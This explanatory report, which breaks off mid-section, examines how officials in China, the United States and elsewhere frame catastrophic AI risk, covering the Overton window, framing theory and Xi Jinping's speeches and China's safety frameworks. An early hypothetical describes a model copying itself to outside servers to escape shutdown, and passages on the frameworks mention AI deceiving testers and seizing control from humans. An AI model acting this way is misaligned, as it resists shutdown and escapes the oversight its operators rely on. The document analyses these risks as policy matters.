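# AI catastrophic risk in public political debate: how officials in China, the United States and elsewhere have framed it

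## What it means for a risk to enter political debate

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI causes mass death, a lasting collapse of society or a permanent loss of human control. The term excludes everyday harms, even serious ones, such as biased hiring software or lost jobs. Until 2023, mainly researchers and a few campaign groups discussed the subject. Since then, heads of government have raised it in public, often while promising to win a race to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments of the United States and China matter most.

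Two open statements brought the subject to a wide public in the spring of 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, warned of "loss of control of our civilization" and put much of the blame on a race between the laboratories. On 30 May, a second nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside "pandemics and nuclear war" as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the prize-winning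 computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors from Chinese universities. No leader from Meta signed. The same day, the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### Three forms of the danger

The term "AI risk" covers at least three dangers that work quite differently, though politicians often speak of them as if they were one.

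Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can reliably stop them. Suppose a company lets a model run its data centres. The model has learned that shutdowns interrupt its tasks, so it copies itself to outside servers before the engineers can switch it off. One such copy would be a nuisance, but it would be a catastrophe if a far more capable system spread to thousands of machines and kept evading the people trying to find it.

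A model can also cause harm by doing what a malicious user asks. The usual example is someone using AI to create bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, gave this example in an email reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023). Such a user could also get help with cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals.

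Armed forces can escalate a conflict by accident even when no machine disobeys its operators and no user is malicious. In one hypothetical case, two navies in a narrow strait each have software that sorts radar tracks and recommends a response. One program mistakes a group of survey drones for incoming missiles. The officers have ninety seconds to decide, trust the recommendation and fire. The other side's software then classifies their shots as the start of a war.

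The differences matter politically because each danger calls for a different remedy. A government could address loss of control by requiring tests before release and limiting what developers may train. It might address bioweapons by restricting who can use a model or screening orders for synthetic DNA. Neither approach would do much for the two navies, which need an understanding with each other. A leader who warns of "risks" without saying which ones therefore commits to very little.

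### The Overton window

The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and that a short text might help. In a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*, published the day the statement was released, the organisers said they hoped to bring the risk of extinction from AI "further into the overton window".

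The Overton window is named after Joseph Overton, who was senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), in the mid-1990s he needed a way to show potential donors how an organisation that doesn't run in elections or cast votes can still influence law. He called his answer the Window of Political Possibilities, and his colleagues renamed it after his death in 2003. Overton never wrote the idea down, as a critic in The New Republic pointed out during the 2016 US election campaign, so the original written account comes from his colleagues. The center's earliest published version for general readers is by a former intern, Russell (2006).

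The Overton window is the range of policies on an issue that are politically possible at a given time. Russell pictures every possible policy arranged along an upright yardstick, from the least government interference to the most, with the window covering one stretch of it. A politician who backs a policy outside the window risks defeat at the next election. Overton's favourite illustration was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s, a politician there could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not safely support charter schools, which are publicly funded and independently run. As parents learned about the alternatives, the window widened until candidates could support charter schools safely. The other edge moved as well, and it became unwise to campaign for taking the new freedoms away.

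A scale of policies for frontier AI might run from no special rules to voluntary promises by companies, compulsory audits and licences for the largest models, a temporary moratorium and finally a ban. The pause letter of 2023 was near the ban end of this scale. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports building it.

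Overton's central claim is that voters, churches, the press and social movements move the window, and politicians choose among the policies inside it. The Mackinac Center describes politicians as "more followers than they are leaders". On this view, advocates should spend their effort on the public and let politicians follow.

The Overton window is a range of policies, so talk about AI can change while that range stays the same. A president may say that AI could end civilisation and still reject every binding rule. Overton's single scale, which orders policies by how much the government interferes, also fits AI badly. A government that funds a national crash programme to develop AI and one that halts training runs both interfere a great deal, so the scale would place these opposite policies near the same end.

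### Can leaders and shocks move the window?

The main objection is that politicians lead public opinion more often than Overton supposed. The Mackinac Center acknowledges that a politician can sometimes shift the window by endorsing something outside it, "but this is rare".

The best evidence that officials can often change voters' views comes from *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler, 2017). Eight Democratic legislators in one Midwestern state agreed to let the researchers randomise the letters they sent to constituents. The researchers first surveyed voters on issues such as the minimum wage and the decriminalisation of marijuana. Each legislator then sent randomly chosen voters an official letter taking a position those voters did not already share. A week later, a telephone survey that appeared unrelated measured voters' views again. In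 the first trial, which involved one legislator, the researchers assigned 1,146 voters to receive a letter or nothing and reached 395 of them in the second survey. Across the trials, voters often adopted the legislator's position, and those who had opposed it did not think worse of the legislator. Letters with long arguments had no visibly different effect from letters with almost none.

These were state legislators writing about familiar issues, and a week is a short time. Butler nonetheless expected a president or a member of Congress to have larger effects, according to WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters' minds, study shows* (2014). That is a guess, though a reasonable one. If he is right, what a head of government says about AI may help shape the public opinion that Overton thought heads of government merely follow.

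Prominent politicians can also change what other people are willing to say in public. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) found that Donald Trump's rise and his victory in 2016 made people more willing to express xenophobic views publicly. Norms that usually last for years changed quickly once people learned how many others had voted for him. The study was not about AI, but the same mechanism could apply. An official who privately fears losing control of AI, but expects colleagues to laugh, may speak up after a president has done so.

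Shocks can also bring a risk into political debate. Public policy scholars call them "focusing events", which the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal possible harm, and that policymakers and the public learn about at almost the same time. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field.

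However, a risk can attract attention more easily than it can change the law. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of school shootings in the United States, which repeatedly capture the agenda but seldom change policy, because rival camps rush to promote their own accounts of the problem. The paper adds that a single event is rarely enough, and that opportunities for change tend to open as experience accumulates. It also found that COVID-19 dominated the agendas of Congress and the press without meeting the classic definition of a focusing event, since it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts. AI could follow either pattern, with an abrupt accident much like the oil spill or a slow build-up of worrying test results.

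The New Republic's critic also objected that a divided country has no single window, because Republican and Democratic voters accept different ranges of policies. This objection is weaker for a new issue on which the parties have not yet divided. The American cases can test whether AI is still such an issue.

### Framing: a race or a shared danger

Rival camps can fight over what an event means because every account of it leaves things out. Communication scholars call this framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that people who frame an issue pick out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and give them prominence, in order to promote a particular view of the matter. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgment and suggest a remedy. Entman's example was the cold-war frame in American news about foreign affairs, which treated a distant civil war as the problem,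 communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told subjects about a disease that threatened 600 people. When they said a programme would save 200, 72 percent of subjects chose it over a gamble, but when they said 400 would die under the same programme, 22 percent chose it.

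Two frames dominate what governments say about frontier AI. Race framing presents AI mainly as a contest that one country must win. Shared-risk framing presents it mainly as a danger to all countries that they should manage together. Take an imaginary new model that finds unknown flaws in software faster than any human expert, and two invented sentences about it:

- **Race framing:** "This model proves that we lead the world, and we must build the next one before our rivals do."
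- **Shared-risk framing:** "This model could open any country's power grid to attack, so we must agree on limits before anyone builds the next one."

Both speakers may have the facts right. In the race version, the problem is falling behind, the cause is a foreign rival and the remedy is speed. In the shared-risk version, the problem is the model itself, the cause is unrestrained development and the remedy is an agreement. Neither speaker mentions the other's concern, and for Entman such omissions matter as much as what a frame includes. When a speaker goes further and treats the rival's lead as a threat to national survival that justifies exceptional measures, scholars of international relations call this securitisation.

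Frames also limit the choice of remedies. Entman recalls that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders debated whether to attack Iraq immediately or give sanctions more time. Hardly any of them proposed negotiation, so the press gave it little coverage and it won few supporters. Something similar could happen to a proposal for joint limits on AI in a capital where everybody debates only how to win. Entman also warns that finding a frame in a text does not show that it persuaded the audience. Many leaders also use both frames in one speech.

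### Five markers of a risk that has entered politics

"Entering political debate" can mean anything from a remark at a press conference to a statute. Five markers separate the stages.

1. **A head of government names the risk.** Ministers and advisers raise many subjects that go no further. A president or party leader speaks for the government, and if Butler is right has the most power to shift opinion.
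2. **The statement names a mechanism.** "AI carries risks" fits job losses as well as extinction. "AI could help terrorists to make a virus" can be checked and argued with, and it suggests a remedy. By this test the famous sentence of May 2023 falls short, since it names an outcome, extinction, and no route to it.
3. **Politicians dispute it in public.** When opponents spend time on rebuttal, they have concluded that ignoring the claim will not make it go away.
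4. **It reaches bills, votes or campaigns.** Here politicians accept some cost, in legislative time, donors' money or support at the polls.
5. **It produces binding action.** A law, an enforceable order or a treaty obliges somebody to do something. Pledges and communiqués, including those from the summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, do not count.

The markers don't have to appear in this order, and a case can stall for years at any of them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) recounts one explanation for such stalls, from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. They describe "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control how people define an issue and who gets access to the institutions that decide it. Until such an arrangement breaks down, a subject can get heavy news coverage without the rules changing.

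Public dispute, bills, votes and campaigns are markers suited to countries with competitive elections. In China, a one-party state, no opposition party attacks the general secretary's view of AI, no candidate runs against it, and a lopsided vote in the legislature is weak evidence of how contested a law was. Overton's model also needs adjusting for China, because it is based on politicians' fear of losing elections. Russell did mention another measure of success, leaving the party strong for one's successor, which also applies in China.

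For China, the evidence has to come from other sources. The closest equivalent to a voting record is the body of authorised texts, which includes leaders' speeches as the official press prints them, party resolutions, five-year plans, legislative programmes and draft standards. Officials negotiate the wording of these texts, so a phrase about loss of control that was absent from the preceding document is a sign that the official position is changing. Permitted disagreement among experts takes the place of disputes between parties. If two well-connected professors argue in print over whether AI could escape human control, the leadership probably has not settled the question or does not mind the argument, although either professor may be expressing only a personal view. Censorship is the hardest evidence to use. A deleted article shows that a subject has become sensitive, but when no articles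 appear, observers outside the country may be unable to tell whether officials suppressed the subject or nobody was interested in it.

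## What China's leaders have said about AI risk

In October 2018, Xi Jinping, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, told the party's most senior officials to make sure AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable". In July 2026, he told an audience of foreign leaders in Shanghai that the world had to keep refining its measures "to forestall loss of control". The wording changed gradually between the two speeches. Analysts disagree about what the change means, partly because the key Chinese terms have several meanings.

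### What "safe" and "controllable" can mean

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. English speakers would usually call it a safety problem if a medical model recommended a fatal dose by mistake, and a security problem if a spy stole the model. A Chinese official can use *anquan* for either, so translators have to choose. In 2018, Xi used the word in a phrase with three adjectives, and *Translation* (2018), by DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy now at Stanford University, rendered it as "secure". Xi repeated the three adjectives in 2025, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Someone who read only the English versions could wrongly conclude that Xi's concern had shifted.

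*Kekong* (可控), "controllable", is vaguer still. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's *Forum* of July 2026 that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A chatbot is controllable in the first sense if it never departs from the party line on Taiwan, a hospital system in the second if hackers can't take it over, and a data centre in the third if Washington can't cut off its supply of chips. Operators could still lose control of a system that was controllable in all three senses.

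Xi Jinping used *kekong* (可控, "controllable") in two senses in an April 2025 speech. He called for China's AI chips and basic software to be *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), which DigiChina's 2025 *Forum* explains as free of problematic foreign dependencies or interference. A few paragraphs later, he called for AI itself to be safe, reliable and *kekong*.

*Shikong* (失控, "loss of control") is narrower than *kekong* ("controllable") and describes a failure rather than a desirable quality. Nobody would use it for a shortage of domestic chips, but it can describe a technology that spreads faster than regulators can follow as well as a machine that does not respond to its operators. Specialists therefore paid attention when *shikong* appeared in Xi's published speeches in 2026.

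### A slogan with few details, 2018 to early 2025

Xi's 2018 phrase comes from a Politburo study session, a meeting at which the party's 24 top officials hear an expert on one subject and the general secretary then gives his views. Party staff prepare the sessions carefully, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, and there can be as many as three dress rehearsals. One lecturer said his session took more than three months to prepare. The leader usually uses the sessions to broadcast opinions he already holds, though policy sometimes follows. For example, the industry ministry's 2021 guidelines on blockchain quoted a 2019 study session. Outsiders normally see only a summary from Xinhua, the state news agency.

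Gao Wen, a professor at Peking University, gave the lecture at the 2018 session, a year after the government published a plan to develop the AI industry. Xi presented AI mainly as a way for China to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition", as DigiChina translates it. He turned to risk near the end, after passages on industry, medicine, smart cities and policing. He told officials to analyse and prevent "potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and support research on AI's legal and ethical questions. Xi did not name any particular risk, at least in the published summary, so it is unclear which meaning of "controllable" he intended.

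In October 2023, Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative, a list of principles for international rules. One principle was that AI should always remain under human control, so this idea was part of Chinese diplomacy well before his Shanghai speech.

In July 2024, the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which set out economic and institutional reforms for the following years. The plenum's decision directed the bureaucracy to act on AI risk by "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation by AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research and advisory group Concordia AI. Nine months later, the newsletter ChinaTalk reported no substantive result. The government had meanwhile helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, but ChinaTalk described it as mostly a venue for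 talking to foreigners.

Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the clearest account of how the leadership connects safety with speed. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he compared safety measures with a car's brakes, saying that drivers who don't trust the brakes can't press the accelerator with confidence. On this view, China should improve AI safety so that it can develop the technology quickly. The comparison doesn't support limiting the pace of development, let alone the moratorium called for in the 2023 pause letter. Xi later used a similar image, describing AI as a "fine steed" that should gallop "with both speed and stability".

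### April 2025: "unprecedented risks and challenges"

The Politburo held its second study session on AI on 25 April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that impressed developers around the world. Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and "unprecedented risks and challenges". According to AI Safety in China, no Chinese government text had applied the latter phrase to AI before.

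The English translation uses "unprecedented" for both the opportunities and the risks, but the original Chinese uses two terms with slightly different meanings. In the bilingual text of *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the opportunities are *qiansuoweiyou* (前所未有), meaning they have never existed before, and the risks are *qiansuoweiyu* (前所未遇), meaning nobody has encountered them before.

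Xi also asked officials to write laws, rules for applications and ethical standards faster, and to build systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks early and responding to emergencies. He did not say who would measure what new models can do, who would decide which results are alarming, or which agency would have the authority to act after an accident. His request raised such mechanisms to the highest political level. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in DigiChina's 2025 forum that China's 2021 AI ethics guidelines and the February 2025 revision of its national emergency plan had already referred to similar ones.

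The warning takes up one of the summary's eight paragraphs and about a tenth of its Chinese text. The headline is about self-reliance and applications. Xi acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies, and called for a concentrated effort on advanced chips and basic software. He also promised help through taxes, government procurement and education. Another paragraph is about assistance to developing countries and common international rules.

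Specialists in DigiChina's 2025 forum drew different conclusions from this text. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called the warning Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date and expected new regulation soon. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the leadership's concern was falling behind the United States, which was restricting China's access to chips. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued that Beijing hoped to win through widespread use of AI and was not racing to build machines with general human-level intelligence.

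Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since 2018. The summary does not mention large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek) or any system more powerful than today's. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, was an expert on computer vision and pattern recognition who had rarely discussed large models in public. If China's leaders had been preoccupied with losing control of frontier AI, they would probably have invited someone else.

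ChinaTalk drew the opposite conclusion from the choice of lecturers. Gao Wen, who spoke in 2018, later co-wrote a paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence. Zheng had called AI a double-edged sword and warned that people had used technology to cause disasters. But ChinaTalk also explains that the party picks lecturers who will tell the Politburo what Xi expects to hear, so their opinions are at best indirect evidence of his. The text best fits Wagner and Zhou's judgment that Xi amplified the existing policy on safety without changing its direction.

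Xi also called AI a potential "international public good", and the dispute over that phrase bears on whether to frame AI as a race or a shared risk. Singer linked the phrase to a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. ChinaTalk objected that the scientists regarded AI *safety* as the public good, since every country gains when somebody prevents a disaster. Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a paragraph about spreading the technology to poorer countries. A government can offer to share AI's benefits without believing that AI poses a shared danger.

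### A phrase missing from the January 2026 summary

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. He said that AI should be "harnessed and controlled by humanity" however the technology evolves, and that countries urgently needed to agree on how to balance development and safety, according to Geopolitechs (2025). He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. A government action plan released the same day described both opportunities and risks, much as Xi had in April. One of its 13 points was about safety and called for risk assessments, testing, emergency response and sharing information about threats.

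Li insisted on human control but did not describe how humans might lose it. Xi came closer on 30 January 2026, at a study session on "future industries". The Xinhua summary, translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping*, contains only a brief instruction to "guard against related risks". The fuller text, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), appeared four months later in *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal. In it, Xi told officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technological loss of control (*jishu shikong*, 技术失控), ethical violations and the misuse of data. He also repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

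The January summary of Xi's speech left out the speech's most specific warning, so the absence of such a warning from summaries of earlier meetings does less to show that he never gave one. Outsiders know the study sessions of 2018 and April 2025 through summaries, and Xi may have talked about loss of control years ago. He also may not have used the exact printed words in January, since party editors can revise a speech before they print it.

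The warning was also broader than AI. The English version, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026), includes quantum technology, biomanufacturing, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and robots among the industries Xi listed. An engineered microbe escaping from a factory would be a technological loss of control, as would an AI system evading its operators.

### Two speeches in July 2026

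Xi spoke to about 4,300 scientists and officials at a national science and technology conference on 8 July 2026. Ethics and safety were the last of six points in the full Chinese text (Hubei Daily, 2026). Under that point, he said the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was becoming more and more apparent, and again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, calls this a rhetorical escalation from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". One sentence is weak evidence for that, especially as Xi also listed AI first among the frontier fields in which the state should organise major projects.

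Nine days later he gave the keynote speech at WAIC, his first appearance there in person. Near the beginning he asked, in the official English text, "How to get along with thinking machines?" The Chinese original in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) is closer to "when machines begin to think", which implies that machine thinking is at an early stage. Xi then made four points, and the second, on safety, contains most of what he said about risk.

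According to the official English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi asked countries to take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously. He said they should pass laws, build systems for monitoring, warning and response, prevent malicious use, and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He mentioned loss of control separately, at the end of the speech.

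"Inherent" translates *neisheng* (内生), literally "arising from within", and "secondary" translates *yansheng* (衍生), "derived". On the most natural reading, a model that deceives its testers poses an inherent risk, while unemployment or fraud resulting from its use is a secondary one. Arcesati sees the distinction as one clue that Xi may worry about flaws in the design of models, though Xi gave no examples. Xi named loss of control as something to prevent but did not explain how it might happen.

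Right after demanding human control, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Ng and Chan of the Associated Press, in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), described this as a longstanding Chinese complaint and connected it with American-led restrictions on technology exports. The Chinese term for national security is *guojia anquan*, so the same word, *anquan*, covers the safety Xi wants from machines and the security he thinks other governments use as a pretext. The complaint also limits what his talk of common danger could lead to, because American officials might defend chip controls as a way to slow the development of dangerous systems, while Xi sees such controls as part of the problem.

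The Chinese foreign ministry's summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), keeps the passage about human control but omits the closing sentence about loss of control (*shikong*). The ministry may have cut it only to save space, but this was the second time in six months that an official summary had left out the phrase, which suggests that *shikong* is not yet a standard slogan like "safe, reliable and controllable".

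The table compares Xi's five statements. The 2018 and April 2025 statements are known from summaries, so a "no" in their columns is weaker evidence than a "no" in the others.

| | Oct 2018 | Apr 2025 | Jan 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the safety passage | a few lines near the end | seventh of eight paragraphs | last of five points | last of six points | second of four points |
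| "Controllable" | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "Unprecedented" risks | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Loss of control | no | no | yes, for new technologies in general | no | yes, for AI |
| AI "always under human control" | no | no | no | no | yes |

Some of Xi's language became milder in 2026. He did not repeat the phrase "unprecedented risks" in any of the three 2026 speeches, and in Shanghai he spoke instead of "challenges to governance". Since April 2025, he has referred most consistently to the three systems for monitoring, warning and response. Safety came last in his 2026 remarks to Chinese officials and scientists, but second in his remarks to foreign leaders.

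### Fear of the machines or a bid for leadership?

In DigiChina's 2026 forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives the most complete explanation of the change. She argues that while Chinese models lagged behind American ones, Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulated applications instead. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, she says, a government that wants to lead global governance must show that it understands what worries other countries and the more than 200 scientists and former heads of state who called for "red lines" on AI in 2025. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

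Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, puts more weight on the speech's audience. She thinks Beijing is trying to win over the many countries that have no frontier laboratories and fear exclusion from an AI-based economy. The speech supports her view, since every precise promise in it was about aid: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi attached no number, deadline or responsible agency to anything he said about safety.

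Xi has also raised AI risk with Chinese audiences, which he would have had little reason to do if he only wanted to impress foreigners. He gave his January speech to the Politburo behind closed doors, and *Qiushi* published it in Chinese for party members. His warning about the double-edged sword was also meant for a Chinese audience.

His exact concern is harder to identify. Arcesati thinks his choice of words could indicate a growing worry about unpredictable AI systems, but she doubts that the leadership shares the international AI safety community's worries about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the keynote treated preserving human judgment and power as part of human control. People could lose control in that sense by gradually leaving their decisions to obedient machines.

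Xi's support for open-source AI is a further reason for doubt. In his first point in Shanghai, he encouraged companies to release their models openly. At the same conference, the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and would, according to the company, be the world's largest open-source model. Once thousands of people have downloaded such a model, nobody can recall it or be sure of switching it off. A leader whose main fear was loss of control would probably hesitate to encourage such releases. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China offers a commercial and political explanation for Xi's support: popular open models can make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, particularly while cheap American alternatives are scarce. Xi may also believe that models are not yet dangerous enough to restrict.

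The two motives together fit the evidence better than either does alone. The domestic speeches suggest some real concern about technologies developing faster than the state can manage them. The prominence of safety in Shanghai, alongside offers to developing countries, suggests a diplomatic motive. There is much less evidence that Xi is thinking of a highly capable system that resists human control.

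### What would settle the question

Statements are easy to make, so the best evidence of official concern would be measures that burden Chinese companies and win little praise abroad. Schaefer expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Tests of whether a model deceives its testers, copies itself or helps a user make a pathogen would be strong evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, while tests of its political answers would only continue existing censorship. Arcesati suggests watching whether technical research on safety accelerates or the government merely tightens its control of the industry.

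Restrictions on open-source models would be harder to interpret. Media reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that Beijing might limit foreign access to some of them. Arcesati points out that the motive could be fear of leaking valuable technology. A ban that applied only to foreigners would suggest that motive, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous in the hands of a Chinese user. A rule that also stopped companies from releasing their strongest models in China would suggest fear that the models themselves are dangerous.

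China's most prominent act since the keynote was its agreement with the United States, in September 2026, to set up a direct line for serious AI incidents. This extends Xi's idea of emergency response across a border, and a government that feared an accident would find it useful. But the line also requires little of China and gives it equal standing with Washington, so a government seeking leadership would have just as much reason to agree to it. If Beijing used the line to report a Chinese laboratory accident that nobody abroad had noticed, that would be much better evidence that it takes the risk seriously.

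## Debate in China among regulators, experts, the press and the public

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control of AI sixteen months before Xi raised it with the Politburo. In September 2024, a standards committee published a document about AI systems that copy themselves and try to take power from humans. Scientists had been warning of such risks for longer, and state newspapers now report on threats to human survival from AI. But China's binding rules on AI have changed much less and still deal mostly with politically sensitive content.

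### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The committee, TC260, writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) lists risks and countermeasures. Most of the risks, such as biased output, leaked data and fake videos, would be familiar in any country. The framework also lists foreign export restrictions on chips and software as a risk alongside faulty algorithms, which reflects the double meaning of *anquan* as both "safety" and "security".

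Two entries concern catastrophes. In one, TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The other, which is the last entry, is the risk of AI "becoming uncontrollable in the future" by acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and attempting to "seize control from humans". TC260 listed this risk under ethics, directly after a paragraph on changing attitudes to jobs and having children.

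Version 2.0 came out in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) called it a significant evolution and pointed to its treatment of weapons and loss of control. However, both warnings were already in version 1.0, as was the remedy Sheehan and Singer quote for weapons, keeping sensitive data about them out of training. Version 2.0 mostly adds an account of how the harm would occur.

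The new text says that developers train models on very broad collections of data, which may include basic knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also have retrieval tools, which let a model look up documents while it answers, and terrorists could use the combination to acquire expertise they lack. The drafters also wrote that nobody can rule out sudden "leaps" in intelligence, after which AI might compete with humanity for control, according to passages in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily. A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and asks for a system that leaves the final decision to people at critical stages. The framework also suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

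Xi has never publicly described how people might lose control of AI, so his regulators are more specific than he is on this point. Their remedies are less convincing. Removing weapons data from a model's training set does little to stop the model from retrieving papers that contain the same information. One-click control would not work on downloaded copies of an open model. Version 2.0 acknowledges that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones, but Sheehan and Singer complain that its only countermeasure is that the assessment of such flaws "should be strengthened".

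### What the law requires

Neither version of the framework is legally binding on companies. The CAC's announcement describes version 2.0 as a "technical document" of the committee, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025).

The framework can still lead to rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of these, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its use and the scale of that use. Sheehan and Singer take this as evidence that the framework is meant mainly for Chinese officials and developers, even though both versions came with an official English translation. They also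 note that the CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly.

The labelling rules were easy to adopt because they serve the party's long-standing interest in controlling information. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out safety evaluations, but these mainly cover politically sensitive content. In 2025 the legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law without creating any new duty, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. The same issue covers new guidelines on emergency response to AI incidents, one of the three systems Xi had asked for that April. The guidelines set out procedures and institutions but mention the risks of frontier models only briefly.

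In 2026 the regulators paid more attention to the subject. A new standards group led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, met on 31 March. Its vice-chairs came from the national computer emergency centre and a research institute of the police ministry. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A few days later TC260 made the safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, one of its priorities for the year.

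The CAC followed in July with an initiative on the global governance of agents, released around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The CAC addressed it to other governments, and Johanna Costigan noted in DigiChina's forum that one section is about "respecting diverse governance models". At the conference, Samm Sacks of New America heard speakers ask whether agents should have legal status and whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers so that somebody could monitor them. These questions concern liability and surveillance more than the possibility of an agent evading its operators.

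According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, by September the regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and the use of AI in biology, and TC260 had issued version 3.0 of its framework. New export controls on AI followed in October, though Concordia AI did not expect them to end the release of open models.

DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its model GLM-5.3, the numbers needed to run a copy, because of the cybersecurity risk. This voluntary delay is the best example of caution before a release. A rule on testing before release would produce a similar decision, but a company can drop a voluntary practice as soon as a competitor gains from ignoring it.

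### How a group of scientists got a safety institute

The experts who worry most about extreme risks have had one clear institutional success, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its history shows how their ideas spread in China and how much those ideas weaken as they spread. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs that history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

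A few Chinese scientists were already worried about catastrophic risk in the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. Xue is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who also advises China's cabinet. In 2023 Britain invited China to its summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain and the United States announced the world's first government institutes for AI safety, and some of the Chinese scientists wanted China to have one too.

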